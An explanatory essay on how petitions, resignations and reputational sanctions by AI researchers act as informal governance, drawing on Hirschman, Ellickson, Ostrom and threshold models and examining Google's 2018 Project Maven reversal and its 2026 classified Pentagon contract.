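# Peer pressure and reputational sanctions as governance in AI research

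## What counts as peer pressure in AI research, and how does it differ from formal rules?

AI researchers and engineers often object to something their employer or a colleague is doing, but they usually have no legal power to stop it. A company can ignore a petition from a thousand of its engineers asking it to drop a military contract, whereas if a legislature bans the contract, the company has to comply or answer to a court. Since the mid-2010s, people in the field have relied heavily on petitions and similar means, and companies have sometimes changed course afterwards. The best-known case is Google's 2018 decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme.

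Peer pressure is an attempt by colleagues or other researchers to change someone's conduct without legal or managerial authority over them. It often works through reputational sanctions, in which a person or organisation loses standing, trust, recruits or collaborators because of their conduct. Formal governance consists of rules that someone has the authority to enforce through law, a contract, a board or a recognised union.

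Peer pressure differs from formal rules in that the people applying it act without formal authority. Severity has little to do with the distinction. A professor whom nobody will work with may suffer more than a company that pays a small fine, yet only the fine is formal. An engineer who asks a colleague to stop working on a weapon is applying peer pressure, while a manager who tells the same colleague to stop is using formal authority. At a conference, a programme committee that rejects a paper for breaking the submission rules is enforcing a formal rule, while a reviewer who declines on principle to read a company's papers is applying peer pressure.

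### The people involved, and why the law left them room

Most of the disputes concern frontier companies, the few that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). University researchers train many of the people these companies hire, and they also publish much of the open research. Both groups present their work at a few annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where volunteers from the field review the papers. Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences, though journals matter too.

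Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, defined the community more broadly, to include graduate students, staff of non-profit organisations, campaigners and some other technology workers. This is a generous definition of a peer, because a campaigner who has never built a model may share the researchers' aims but cannot withhold skilled labour from a company or refuse to review its papers.

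So much depended on informal means partly because formal rules were still being discussed or drafted. By the end of the period Belfield surveyed, 2013 to 2019, governments had spent years discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on a ban, and the European Union was still preparing its AI law. Many of the contested decisions were also ordinary business choices (which customers to serve, which products to build), and the law normally leaves those to management. Unions could have given staff a formal say, but few technology workers belong to one.

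Informal influence can also shape law. The European Commission convened 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. Belfield noted that the responsible commissioner strongly indicated the coming regulation would build on their work. Experts tend to have most influence early, before the terms of a debate are settled.

### The tools and their costs

Five tools are common. They differ in the burden they place on the people who use them and in the harm they can do to the target.

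| Tool | Cost to the user | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Petition or open letter | A few minutes; some risk with management for those who sign by name | Embarrassment, and evidence that staff or peers object |
| Walkout | Lost working time, and open identification as a dissenter | Interrupted work and press coverage |
| Refusal to collaborate | Lost joint projects, data, funding or invitations | Lost partners and standing |
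| Resignation | Lost salary, shares and inside access | Lost skill that may be hard to replace |
| Public criticism | Time, possible retaliation, and the critic's own credibility if the criticism is wrong | Lost trust among peers, recruits or customers |

The same act is much riskier for some people than for others. Belfield cited a 2018 newspaper report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Someone earning that much can afford several months without work and can probably find a similar job. A contractor who labels data by the task doesn't have that security. Even well-paid engineers face constraints, because many technology companies use non-disclosure agreements, which forbid staff to reveal company information and can limit what they say in public even after they leave.

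Outsiders also press AI companies, through street protests and consumer boycotts. This is not peer pressure, because the protesters are neither colleagues nor fellow researchers, and it is relevant here only when they act together with people in the field, which does happen. Belfield observed that technology workers have been good at winning press attention and public support, and argued that this matters more at a company like Google, which depends on the public using its services, than at Palantir, a data-analysis firm that relies on large clients. When staff at a consumer company petition it, the company therefore also risks its customers hearing about it.

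### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. Exit includes resignations and refusals to collaborate, while voice includes petitions and public criticism. A walkout is mostly voice, but it gains some of the force of exit by showing the company what it would be like to lose those employees.

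Lowenstein (2025) illustrates the difference between complaining and leaving with a restaurant. A diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked sends a clear message, which she may ignore. Never coming back is more forceful, but the owner cannot tell whether the hamburger was the reason. Leaving also ends the diner's chance to complain later, whereas a diner who complains can still leave.

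An AI company has the same difficulty working out why a researcher resigned. People leave for money, for family reasons or for a better project at a rival, so a company that doesn't want to treat a resignation as a protest can attribute it to one of these reasons instead. Researchers who publish their reasons are trying to prevent this by adding voice to exit, but they can still no longer take part in the meetings where the decision they objected to will come up again.

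Loyalty, the third term, is the attachment that keeps a dissatisfied person from leaving. It can give voice time to work, because a loyal employee stays and argues. But an employee who has lost all attachment to the company may also stay, because leaving early would mean forfeiting shares, and from outside the two look much alike.

Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally free of such burdens except where loyalty is present, and that this comparison had made voice look worse. By then he thought he had underrated voice, partly because the effort can become a benefit for people who find taking part worthwhile in itself. That may help explain why busy engineers organise petitions that are unlikely to succeed.

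Scholars disagree about whether being able to leave a job easily strengthens employees' voice within it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave the optimistic view in a 2019 interview that Belfield quoted: "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet." Because researchers were scarce, he thought each had a lot of power. They do seem readier to leave than other technology workers. In a small British survey that Belfield cited, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

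Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objected to the idea that power comes only from being able to leave easily. People who cannot easily leave have a reason to organise and speak up, which a theory based only on exit overlooks. At an AI company, the worry is that the most determined objectors will leave first, along with the people who would have organised the next petition. Hirschman's later work suggests that this outcome is not fixed. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, he described how mass flight from East Germany and mass demonstrations inside it together brought down the government in 1989, although people had previously experienced the two mainly as alternatives.

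### What ranchers and irrigators have to do with it

Hirschman's terms describe a person's options but do not explain how a group without a police force gets its members to behave. The best evidence on that comes from far outside computing.

In 1982 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed landowners in Shasta County, a rural part of northern California, about cattle that strayed onto other people's land. In some areas of the county a cattle owner was strictly liable for the damage, and in others usually not. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that this legal difference did not affect how neighbours settled their disputes. Nearly all the landowners thought that owners should keep their animals off a neighbour's grass, whatever the law was, and in most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over stray cattle.

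The neighbours had other ways of keeping order. They put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. If the account became too lopsided, they gossiped. If gossip failed, they might herd the animals somewhere very inconvenient, threaten to shoot them or complain to a county official. Only a few eccentrics hired lawyers. One farmer lost several tons of hay to a rancher's cattle and turned down the rancher's offer to replace it, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt.

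All this depended on people dealing with one another over many things, such as water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expecting to do so for years. It broke down with the rancher who owed the hay, whom Ellickson called Frank Ellis. Ellis did not care what the smaller landowners thought of him. They reported him to the cattlemen's association, guessing that he would at least care what other big ranchers thought, but he did not care about that either. Eventually one neighbour sued and settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid.

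Ellickson expanded the study into a 1991 book, *Order without Law*. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of the book, summarises its central thesis as that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise the welfare of their members. Ranchers bore most of the damage from each other's cattle, so a rule that suited ranchers was probably a decent rule. But many of the people whom an AI system might harm are not AI researchers, so a norm could suit the profession very well while doing nothing for them. The review also points out that Ellickson did not explain where such norms come from.

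The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, where everyone is tempted to take too much. The arrangements that lasted had clear membership and gave most of the people under the rules a say in making them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, and penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders. Ostrom and her colleagues compared field cases and found none in which users relied on the "grim trigger", a threat to stop cooperating for good after one violation. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work adds that people are more likely to break rules that outsiders impose or that powerful insiders dictate.

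Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory games in which eight people drew on a shared resource. Players overused it even more than standard theory predicted when they could not talk, and did much better when they could talk face to face. In another version, players could pay to fine one another. Fines reduced the overuse, but players spent so much on punishment that they lost much of the gain, and some seem to have fined cooperative players out of revenge. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of penalties did best, earning about 90% of the possible maximum. So punishment by peers can work well, but it can be wasteful or spiteful when nobody has agreed how to use it. Shasta County had a similar problem. Six landowners freely told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill a neighbour's stray cow, though doing so was a crime.

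### How well AI research fits the pattern

AI researchers meet repeatedly. Belfield described a community that attends the same major conferences, publishes on the same websites and shares norms of responsibility and mutual support. A researcher who treats a colleague badly this year may need that colleague's review or recommendation next year. Penalties among researchers range from a private word, to a refusal to write papers together, to open criticism.

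Visibility is patchier, since anyone can read a published paper but few people can see a company's contracts or unreleased models. Google's Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored Chinese search engine, was secret until August 2018, so staff who did not know about it could not object. Two anonymous employees who circulated a letter against it called fighting one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Agreement on norms is patchy too. Most researchers would condemn faked results, but they have long disagreed about military work.

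AI research differs most from the close-knit groups studied earlier in how power is distributed. Legal scholars who followed Ellickson describe a close-knit group as one in which power is broadly distributed and information circulates easily. Ranchers could retaliate against each other on roughly equal terms, and Ostrom's irrigators helped write their own rules. An AI company can dismiss an engineer, but the engineer cannot fine the company or vote on its contracts. This suggests that informal control should work best when researchers judge one another's published work, and worst when staff confront managers who keep their plans secret and care little about the staff's opinion of them. Staff can offset some of this imbalance while their skills are scarce.

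### Telling success from coincidence

People who organise a petition tend to credit it with whatever happens next, and companies tend to say that they were going to do it anyway. Four questions help to judge between them:

1. **Demand.** What exactly did people ask for?
2. **Concession.** Did the target change a decision, contract, policy or release in answer? A statement of sympathy does not count.
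3. **Durability.** Was the change still in force at least twelve months later?
4. **Rival explanations.** Could something else have produced it, such as a lawsuit, a coming law, lost customers or a contract that was no longer worth having?

Pressure can also backfire, which means that it leaves its aim, or people's means of pressing for it, worse off than before.

In the Google walkout of November 2018, about 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work to protest against sexual harassment and misconduct at the company. Google then stopped requiring its full-time workers to take disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court, a practice known as forced arbitration. This policy change counts as a concession, though it did not cover the contractors who had also walked out. Calling it durable would require checking that the new policy was still in force a year later. Press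 coverage of the harassment claims might have pushed Google in the same direction without a walkout. Belfield wrote that the walkout "contributed" to the change, which is about as much as a single case like this can support.

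## How does pressure from colleagues change a decision?

A company that receives a petition from its staff can refuse and risk losing people and damaging its reputation, or concede and risk losing a customer or a product. Staff have leverage to the extent that they can credibly threaten the company with losses if it refuses. Belfield borrowed a definition from labour economics in which a party's bargaining power depends on how much it can hurt the other by holding out and how well it can bear being hurt in return. A company with plenty of qualified applicants can hold out for longer, as can an engineer with savings.

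### When conceding is cheaper than refusing

If managers care only about the company's costs, they should concede when

D × R + H + S > C

D is the number of additional people they expect to leave if they refuse, and R is the average cost of replacing one of them, including the work that stalls in the meantime. H is the cost of losing recruits who would otherwise have joined, S is the cost of damage to the company's reputation, and C is the cost of conceding.

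In a hypothetical case, 400 employees of a company sign a petition against a government contract. Managers expect 20 of the signers to leave if the company keeps the contract, and replacing them would cost $2 million each, or $40 million in total. They also expect five good candidates to turn down job offers, at the same $2 million each, and estimate the damage to the company's reputation at $10 million. Keeping the contract would therefore cost $60 million and bring in a profit of $45 million, so dropping it is cheaper.

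| Imaginary case | Departures | Cost of replacing each person | Total cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | $2m | $60m | $45m | Concede |
| Staff are easier to replace | 20 | $1m | $35m | $45m | Refuse |
| The contract is worth more | 20 | $2m | $60m | $200m | Refuse |
| The contract is worth more and more people leave | 100 | $2m | $220m | $200m | Concede |

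With the $45 million contract, refusing becomes cheaper than conceding if replacing each person who leaves costs less than $1.4 million. With the $200 million contract, conceding is cheaper only if more than 90 people would leave, which is over a fifth of the signers, compared with one in twenty for the smaller contract. The same petition could therefore succeed against a small contract but fail against a large one, even if the staff felt just as strongly about both.

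Managers have to guess most of these numbers, and both sides try to influence their guesses. Organisers want managers to expect many departures, while managers want staff to believe that departures would barely affect the company. Conceding can also lose the company more than the contract. Employees who supported the work may leave, other customers may doubt the company's reliability, and staff may soon petition again.

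Competition also makes a company more reluctant to concede, because a rival may take whatever the company gives up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 leading AI developers increasingly thought progress might soon have to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. If staff at every rival won the same demand, no company would lose ground to the others by conceding, so organisers have a good reason to recruit signers across companies.

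### Why people who object may stay silent

Managers estimate how many people will leave partly from how many object openly, which can be a very poor guide to the total number who object. Granovetter (1978) explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using riots as the main example and strikes as another. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in, because at that point the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

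Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a petition. Each has a threshold, which is the number of signatures they need to see before signing. One employee has a threshold of 0 and will sign even if nobody else does, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. That is enough for the employee with threshold 1, their two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have signed.

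If the employee who needed to see one signature instead needs to see two, the employee with threshold 0 still signs, but nobody else will sign second. The petition ends with one name instead of 100, even though the other 99 employees have the same views as before.

Granovetter also put this mathematically. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then

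r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of staff have signed by Tuesday, Wednesday's total will be F(60%), the share of staff whose threshold is 60% or lower. Signing stops when F(r) = r, because everyone the current total could persuade has already signed. In the original group, F(1%) is 2%, so the petition keeps growing. After the change, F(1%) is 1%, so it stops there.

An organiser can therefore predict little from a group's average enthusiasm. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) compared a group who were keen to act together but had nobody willing to start with a group whose thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99. The keen group did nothing, while everyone in the other group joined, even though its average threshold of 49.5 indicates much weaker interest. So a manager shouldn't assume that everyone who signs a petition is angry or that everyone who doesn't sign is content.

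Thresholds also depend on how much a person has to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, since joining a small strike is dangerous for someone with an insecure job. Contractors and employees on work visas at an AI company are in a similar position.

In a real company, some people who dislike a project will say they support it, rather than merely waiting as Granovetter's employees do. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification, which means expressing a different preference in public than one would in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, people choose what to say by weighing the effect on their reputation, which depends on how many others publicly take the same side, against the psychological discomfort of being untrue to themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it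 is so small.

Preference falsification, or misstating one's real views under social pressure, misleads everyone. An engineer who doubts a contract but praises it in a meeting makes other doubters think they are more isolated than they are, so they praise it too. Kuran used this to explain why revolutions often come as a surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Kuran later argued in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments before 1989 misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

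The theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a petition suddenly gathers a thousand names, the explanation is that people had been hiding their objections, but if few people sign, they may still be hiding them. People also change their minds during a campaign. *#MeToo as a Revolutionary Cascade* applies the theory to the movement against sexual harassment, but adds that such movements change people's preferences and beliefs as well as revealing them. A late signer may therefore have objected all along or been persuaded by earlier signers, and finding out which would take a secret poll before the petition started.

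### How the design of a petition can help

Organisers can't do much about people's thresholds, but they can change what people know about each other. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, explained why it isn't enough for everyone to know a fact. Someone deciding whether to attend a rally needs to know that other people know about it, and that those people expect others to come. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

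Chwe described an experiment in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, where Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera against violence towards women. People who listened to it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitudes. Attitudes did change among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The content was the same, but people who heard it in public also knew that their neighbours had heard it. Likewise, a chief executive who receives 300 private emails learns that 300 people object, but the senders learn nothing about each other.

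A public list of names shows people where their colleagues stand, and across companies it can address the fear of acting alone. That was the explicit purpose of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter in which Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic's limits on military use. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", a tactic they said worked only while nobody knew where the others stood.

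The first people to sign a public list take a risk. Organisers can lower it by checking that each signer works at the company, then withholding the name and publishing only that someone signed or who employs them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company staff, had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Without the anonymous option, the list might have been almost a quarter shorter.

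When signatures are anonymous, readers have to trust the organisers' checks, and signers have to trust the organisers to keep their names secret. The obvious way to check a signer's employment is to email their work address, but the employer may be able to see that message. Colleagues also can't tell from an anonymous signature whether a particular person they respect has signed.

Another option is to hold every signature back until enough people have signed. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed this method for allegations of sexual harassment, where the first person to complain must often face alone any attack on their credibility. A trusted intermediary keeps each complaint secret and forwards it only when a preset number of people have complained about the same person. Someone who deposits a complaint doesn't know whether anyone else already has, so later complaints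 are less likely to be copies of earlier ones. Chwe described Callisto, a reporting system then in development that would work this way. Ayres and Unkovic thought the method could also help whistle-blowers.

Such a quota would rescue the petition that stopped at one name. Suppose the organisers promise to publish nothing until they have 50 signatures. Everyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can now sign safely, because their name will appear with at least 49 others. Exactly 50 of the 100 employees have such a threshold, even after the second person's threshold changed. Once the organisers publish those 50 names, the employee with threshold 50 signs, and the petition continues to 100.

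However, a quota that is too high can do harm. If only 40 people are willing to sign on those terms, their objections stay secret, even though some of them would have signed an ordinary petition. Ayres and Unkovic had the same worry about complaints that the intermediary never passes on, and wanted people to keep the right to complain openly at any time. A low quota reduces this risk, and in the example even a quota of three would have been enough.

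All of these designs assume that people become more willing to act when they learn that others will. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found the opposite in Hong Kong. They asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to join an annual protest march and how many classmates they thought would go. A day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates actually planned to attend. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to go, while those who had guessed too high did the reverse.

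The researchers found some evidence for several explanations. Students may have thought that a large march could succeed without them, that it would provoke a crackdown, or that attending a small march would better show their friends how committed they were. The researchers did not claim that all protests work this way, and thought it most likely in long-running movements and under governments that allow some freedom. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so people are probably less tempted to leave it to others. But someone who sees 900 names may reasonably conclude that one more won't matter, especially at a company where petitions have become routine.

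### Why a resignation means more than a signature

Managers can't be sure from signatures how many employees would quit, even if a thousand sign. An employee who would never quit can sign as easily as one who is already looking for another job. In the imaginary company, 400 signatures could mean five departures or 100, and the right decision depends on how many would leave.

Economists call an action a costly signal if people who don't mean it would lose too much by taking it. Resigning is one example, because few people would give up their job over something that only mildly bothers them. The strength of the signal depends on how much the person gives up, so a researcher who resigns in protest and starts a better-paid job at a rival the next week sends a weaker one. Signing by name is also a stronger signal than signing anonymously. Organisers therefore face a difficult choice, because anonymity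 attracts more people but managers learn less from each signature.

Resigning sends a stronger signal, but it also removes a determined objector from the institution. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) discussed this trade-off after at least six US prosecutors resigned over political interference in a case. It accepted that resigning can be a useful signal, but called every principled resignation "an adverse selection" because an institution gets worse if good people leave and bad people stay.

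The threshold model shows how large that loss can be. If the employee with threshold 0 resigns before the next petition, nobody starts it, so none of the remaining 99 signs. A manager who understood this might welcome the resignation. But if the employee publicly explains the resignation, it could lower other people's thresholds by showing them that someone they respect takes the matter seriously. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

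Threatening to resign would avoid the loss that comes with actually resigning, if managers believed the threat. But a threat, like a signature, requires little sacrifice until someone carries it out. It is most believable when the person has another job offer, has left a job over principle before, or has publicly told colleagues the conditions for resigning and would be embarrassed to stay if they were met.

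### Who pays to punish

Another problem with reputational sanctions is that the people who impose them usually lose something by doing so. Suppose ten university research groups could get a company to change its conduct by refusing to work with it. Each group would gain a benefit worth 3 from the change, but each group that refused would lose data and funding worth 2. If the boycott works, a group that joined it ends up with 1. If nine groups are enough, a group that keeps working with the company while the other nine boycott it ends up with 3. Each group would therefore prefer to leave the boycott to the others, and if they all wait for each other, none of them will boycott the company.

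A free rider benefits from other people's good conduct without contributing. Punishment can deter free riders, but *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that it may take effort and provoke retaliation. People who behave well but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than those who punish, which researchers who study cooperation call the second-order free-rider problem. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* adds that people who withdraw from cooperation instead of punishing lose whatever they were gaining from it. A scientist who stops collaborating with a frontier company gets away from its free riders but also loses access to its models and computing power.

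Some forms of punishment burden the punisher more than others. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, built a mathematical model in which cooperators could shut free riders out of the shared benefits. Exclusion overcame the second-order problem, in which people leave the punishing to others, even when it burdened the excluders and sometimes failed. This is plausible partly because the remaining members have fewer people to share with. That reasoning applies quite well to a small workshop with limited places, but much less well to excluding a company that supplies most of what the others want to share.

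Gossip takes even less effort. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* lists it with exclusion among the methods that theorists think can deter cheating, though it notes that most observations of punishment come from laboratories. The wasteful fines in Ostrom's games also showed that people are more willing to punish than the simple theory implies. A profession that relies on its members to punish bad conduct could therefore easily see too little punishment of hard targets, such as a powerful company, and too much of easy ones, such as an unpopular individual.

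### Do AI researchers have a shared culture?

Belfield used two frameworks to explain why AI researchers had some notable successes between 2013 and 2019. One treats them as workers bargaining with employers. The other treats them as an epistemic community, a network of experts recognised as having knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

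The epistemic framework includes persuasion, which the cost comparison leaves out. A manager or minister may change a decision because an expert has convinced them that a system is dangerous, even if nobody threatens to leave. Drawing on earlier research, Belfield listed conditions that make this more likely: the issue is important but uncertain, and the experts have access to decision-makers, have respected data, act early, and are more credible and united than their opponents. Belfield thought that AI researchers largely met these conditions in 2020, but was unsure whether they would remain united, particularly over military work. A larger field, whose members had not all spent years at the same small conferences, might be less cohesive, though university courses in AI ethics might help unite it.

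In 2026, employees of leading AI companies were more united than Belfield might have expected, at least on one question. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People at competing companies clearly share some beliefs about the risks.

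But the statement was fairly easy to agree on. Its signers asked a government to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask their employers to give up anything immediately. In a copy of the list from its first day, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, compared with 191 at Google, a far larger company. When chief executives sign alongside their staff, the list shows that they agree but gives little evidence of what the staff could make an unwilling executive do.

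How far AI researchers agreed also depended on the subject. A letter about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, appeared shortly before "Pacing the Frontier", and Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Anthropic instead published its own position, in which Amodei emphasised the danger of misuse and of authoritarian governments building more powerful models. AI researchers seem to form a single epistemic community about some risks, but several competing ones about who should have access to the technology.

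### Are AI researchers still scarce?

Belfield's bargaining framework depends on staff being hard to replace. Estimates of the world's AI talent in 2020 ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. The gap matters because a company deciding whether to ignore a petition needs to know who could realistically replace the signers. Belfield took high salaries as evidence that demand exceeded supply, but expected many more graduates, which would reduce staff's leverage unless demand grew even faster. Belfield also thought companies might need people with less specialised skills if they moved from research towards applying existing methods.

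Six years later, the best researchers were still very scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for them in 2025 had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. This is direct evidence that at least one investor thought the threat of departures was real.

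The scarcity of top researchers doesn't give everyone leverage. If replacing one researcher would cost $100 million, that person's threat to leave outweighs the combined threats of 40 engineers who would cost $2 million each to replace. In 2020, Belfield treated bargaining power as something the AI community had, while recognising that it varied between a researcher with a doctorate and a contractor doing online tasks. By 2026 it also varied enormously among researchers. Automating research could widen these differences if it makes ordinary engineers easier to replace before it affects the most sought-after scientists.

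Curi gives two examples of what this leverage may have achieved at OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the company's policy positions ultimately followed from what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they saw as inevitable.

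The donation is the clearer case of a changed decision, but dropping it saved Brockman $25 million, so even mild pressure could have been enough. It is therefore weak evidence that researchers could make OpenAI give up a profitable contract. In the same week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi interpreted the firings as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits.

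Belfield suggested in an appendix that employees might have a kind of veto over military AI, which is stronger than bargaining power, because companies and the US government could not begin widespread work on autonomous weapons unless employees agreed to do it. That would be true if nearly all of them refused. But a project that needs 30 engineers can go ahead at a company with 2,000 even if 1,900 object, provided 30 of the other 100 have the right skills. To stop the project, the objectors must then persuade those 30 or convince managers that enough of the 1,900 will leave.

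## Why did Google give way over military AI in 2018 but not in 2026?

In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of employees objected. In April 2026, it signed a much broader one despite employees' objections, and kept it. Too much changed in between to isolate a single cause, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help choose targets. Google had not announced its role, and many employees found out in early 2018, when details spread on an internal mailing list and then reached the press. Roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition against the work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. According to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*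 (2026), managers resisted at first but decided in June not to renew the contract.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and named Maven as one that employee protests had halted. No law or lawsuit offers an obvious alternative explanation for Google's decision in 2018. Conceding was easier because the contract was due to expire, so managers didn't have to break it.

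Google published its AI Principles the same month. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, quotes the passages that mattered to the staff in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google said it would not build AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner credits these principles with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required certifications.

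The principles did not rule out other military work. A general-purpose model such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, has no single principal purpose, so even the original text might not have clearly barred the contract Google signed in 2026.

DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, went further in a separate 2018 pledge, promising to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. Hassabis has also said that Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

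Employees had no way to enforce Google's principles or the pledge. Google could rewrite the principles whenever it liked, and the pledge set no penalty for people who broke it.

### How the promises wore away

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. The bans had lasted more than six and a half years, so they easily pass the twelve-month test for a durable concession. But they were gone by the time the Pentagon wanted Google's most capable models.

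Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", and argued that companies needed to work with democratic governments. Turner understands Google's new test to be whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a principle has to bind people in advance, and nobody can break a promise to decide each case when it arises. Hassabis's position is easier to defend as a change of policy than as continuity, because the new text dropped the old text's exclusion of certain uses. Someone can reasonably think that a flat ban was a mistake.

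Google had been returning to military work before it changed the text of its AI principles. Its leaders had taken three years to clear the way for such contracts, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its military customers, according to TIME, which saw a copy. Google was still supplying Israel's military in 2026.

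### What Google agreed to in April 2026

In January 2026 a Pentagon strategy memo required AI contracts to include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memo, notes that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. Anthropic refused such terms and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, while OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted them.

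On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work. The signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google cannot monitor its models on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems, so it would have to trust what the military said about their use. News that Google had signed a classified military deal came out that night. About a week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had around 1,000 signatures. That was a quarter of the Maven total, and Google's workforce had roughly doubled since 2018.

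The full contract is classified. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* traces its reported wording to an anonymous source cited by The Information, a technology news site. According to The Information, the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but also says the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

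Lawyers see several reasons why those limits would be hard to enforce:

- The words "should not" express an expectation. Experts told Nolan that they impose no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.
- Another passage, quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
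- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, understood this to mean that if a technical safeguard blocks a lawful use, Google has to remove it.
- A great deal of surveillance is lawful. US agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles, which legal experts say could amount to mass surveillance.

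The sentence about limits is also ambiguous. The condition about human oversight comes after both surveillance and weapons, so a government lawyer could argue that supervised mass surveillance is acceptable. Even a firmer promise would be hard to enforce, because Google can't see what happens on a classified network.

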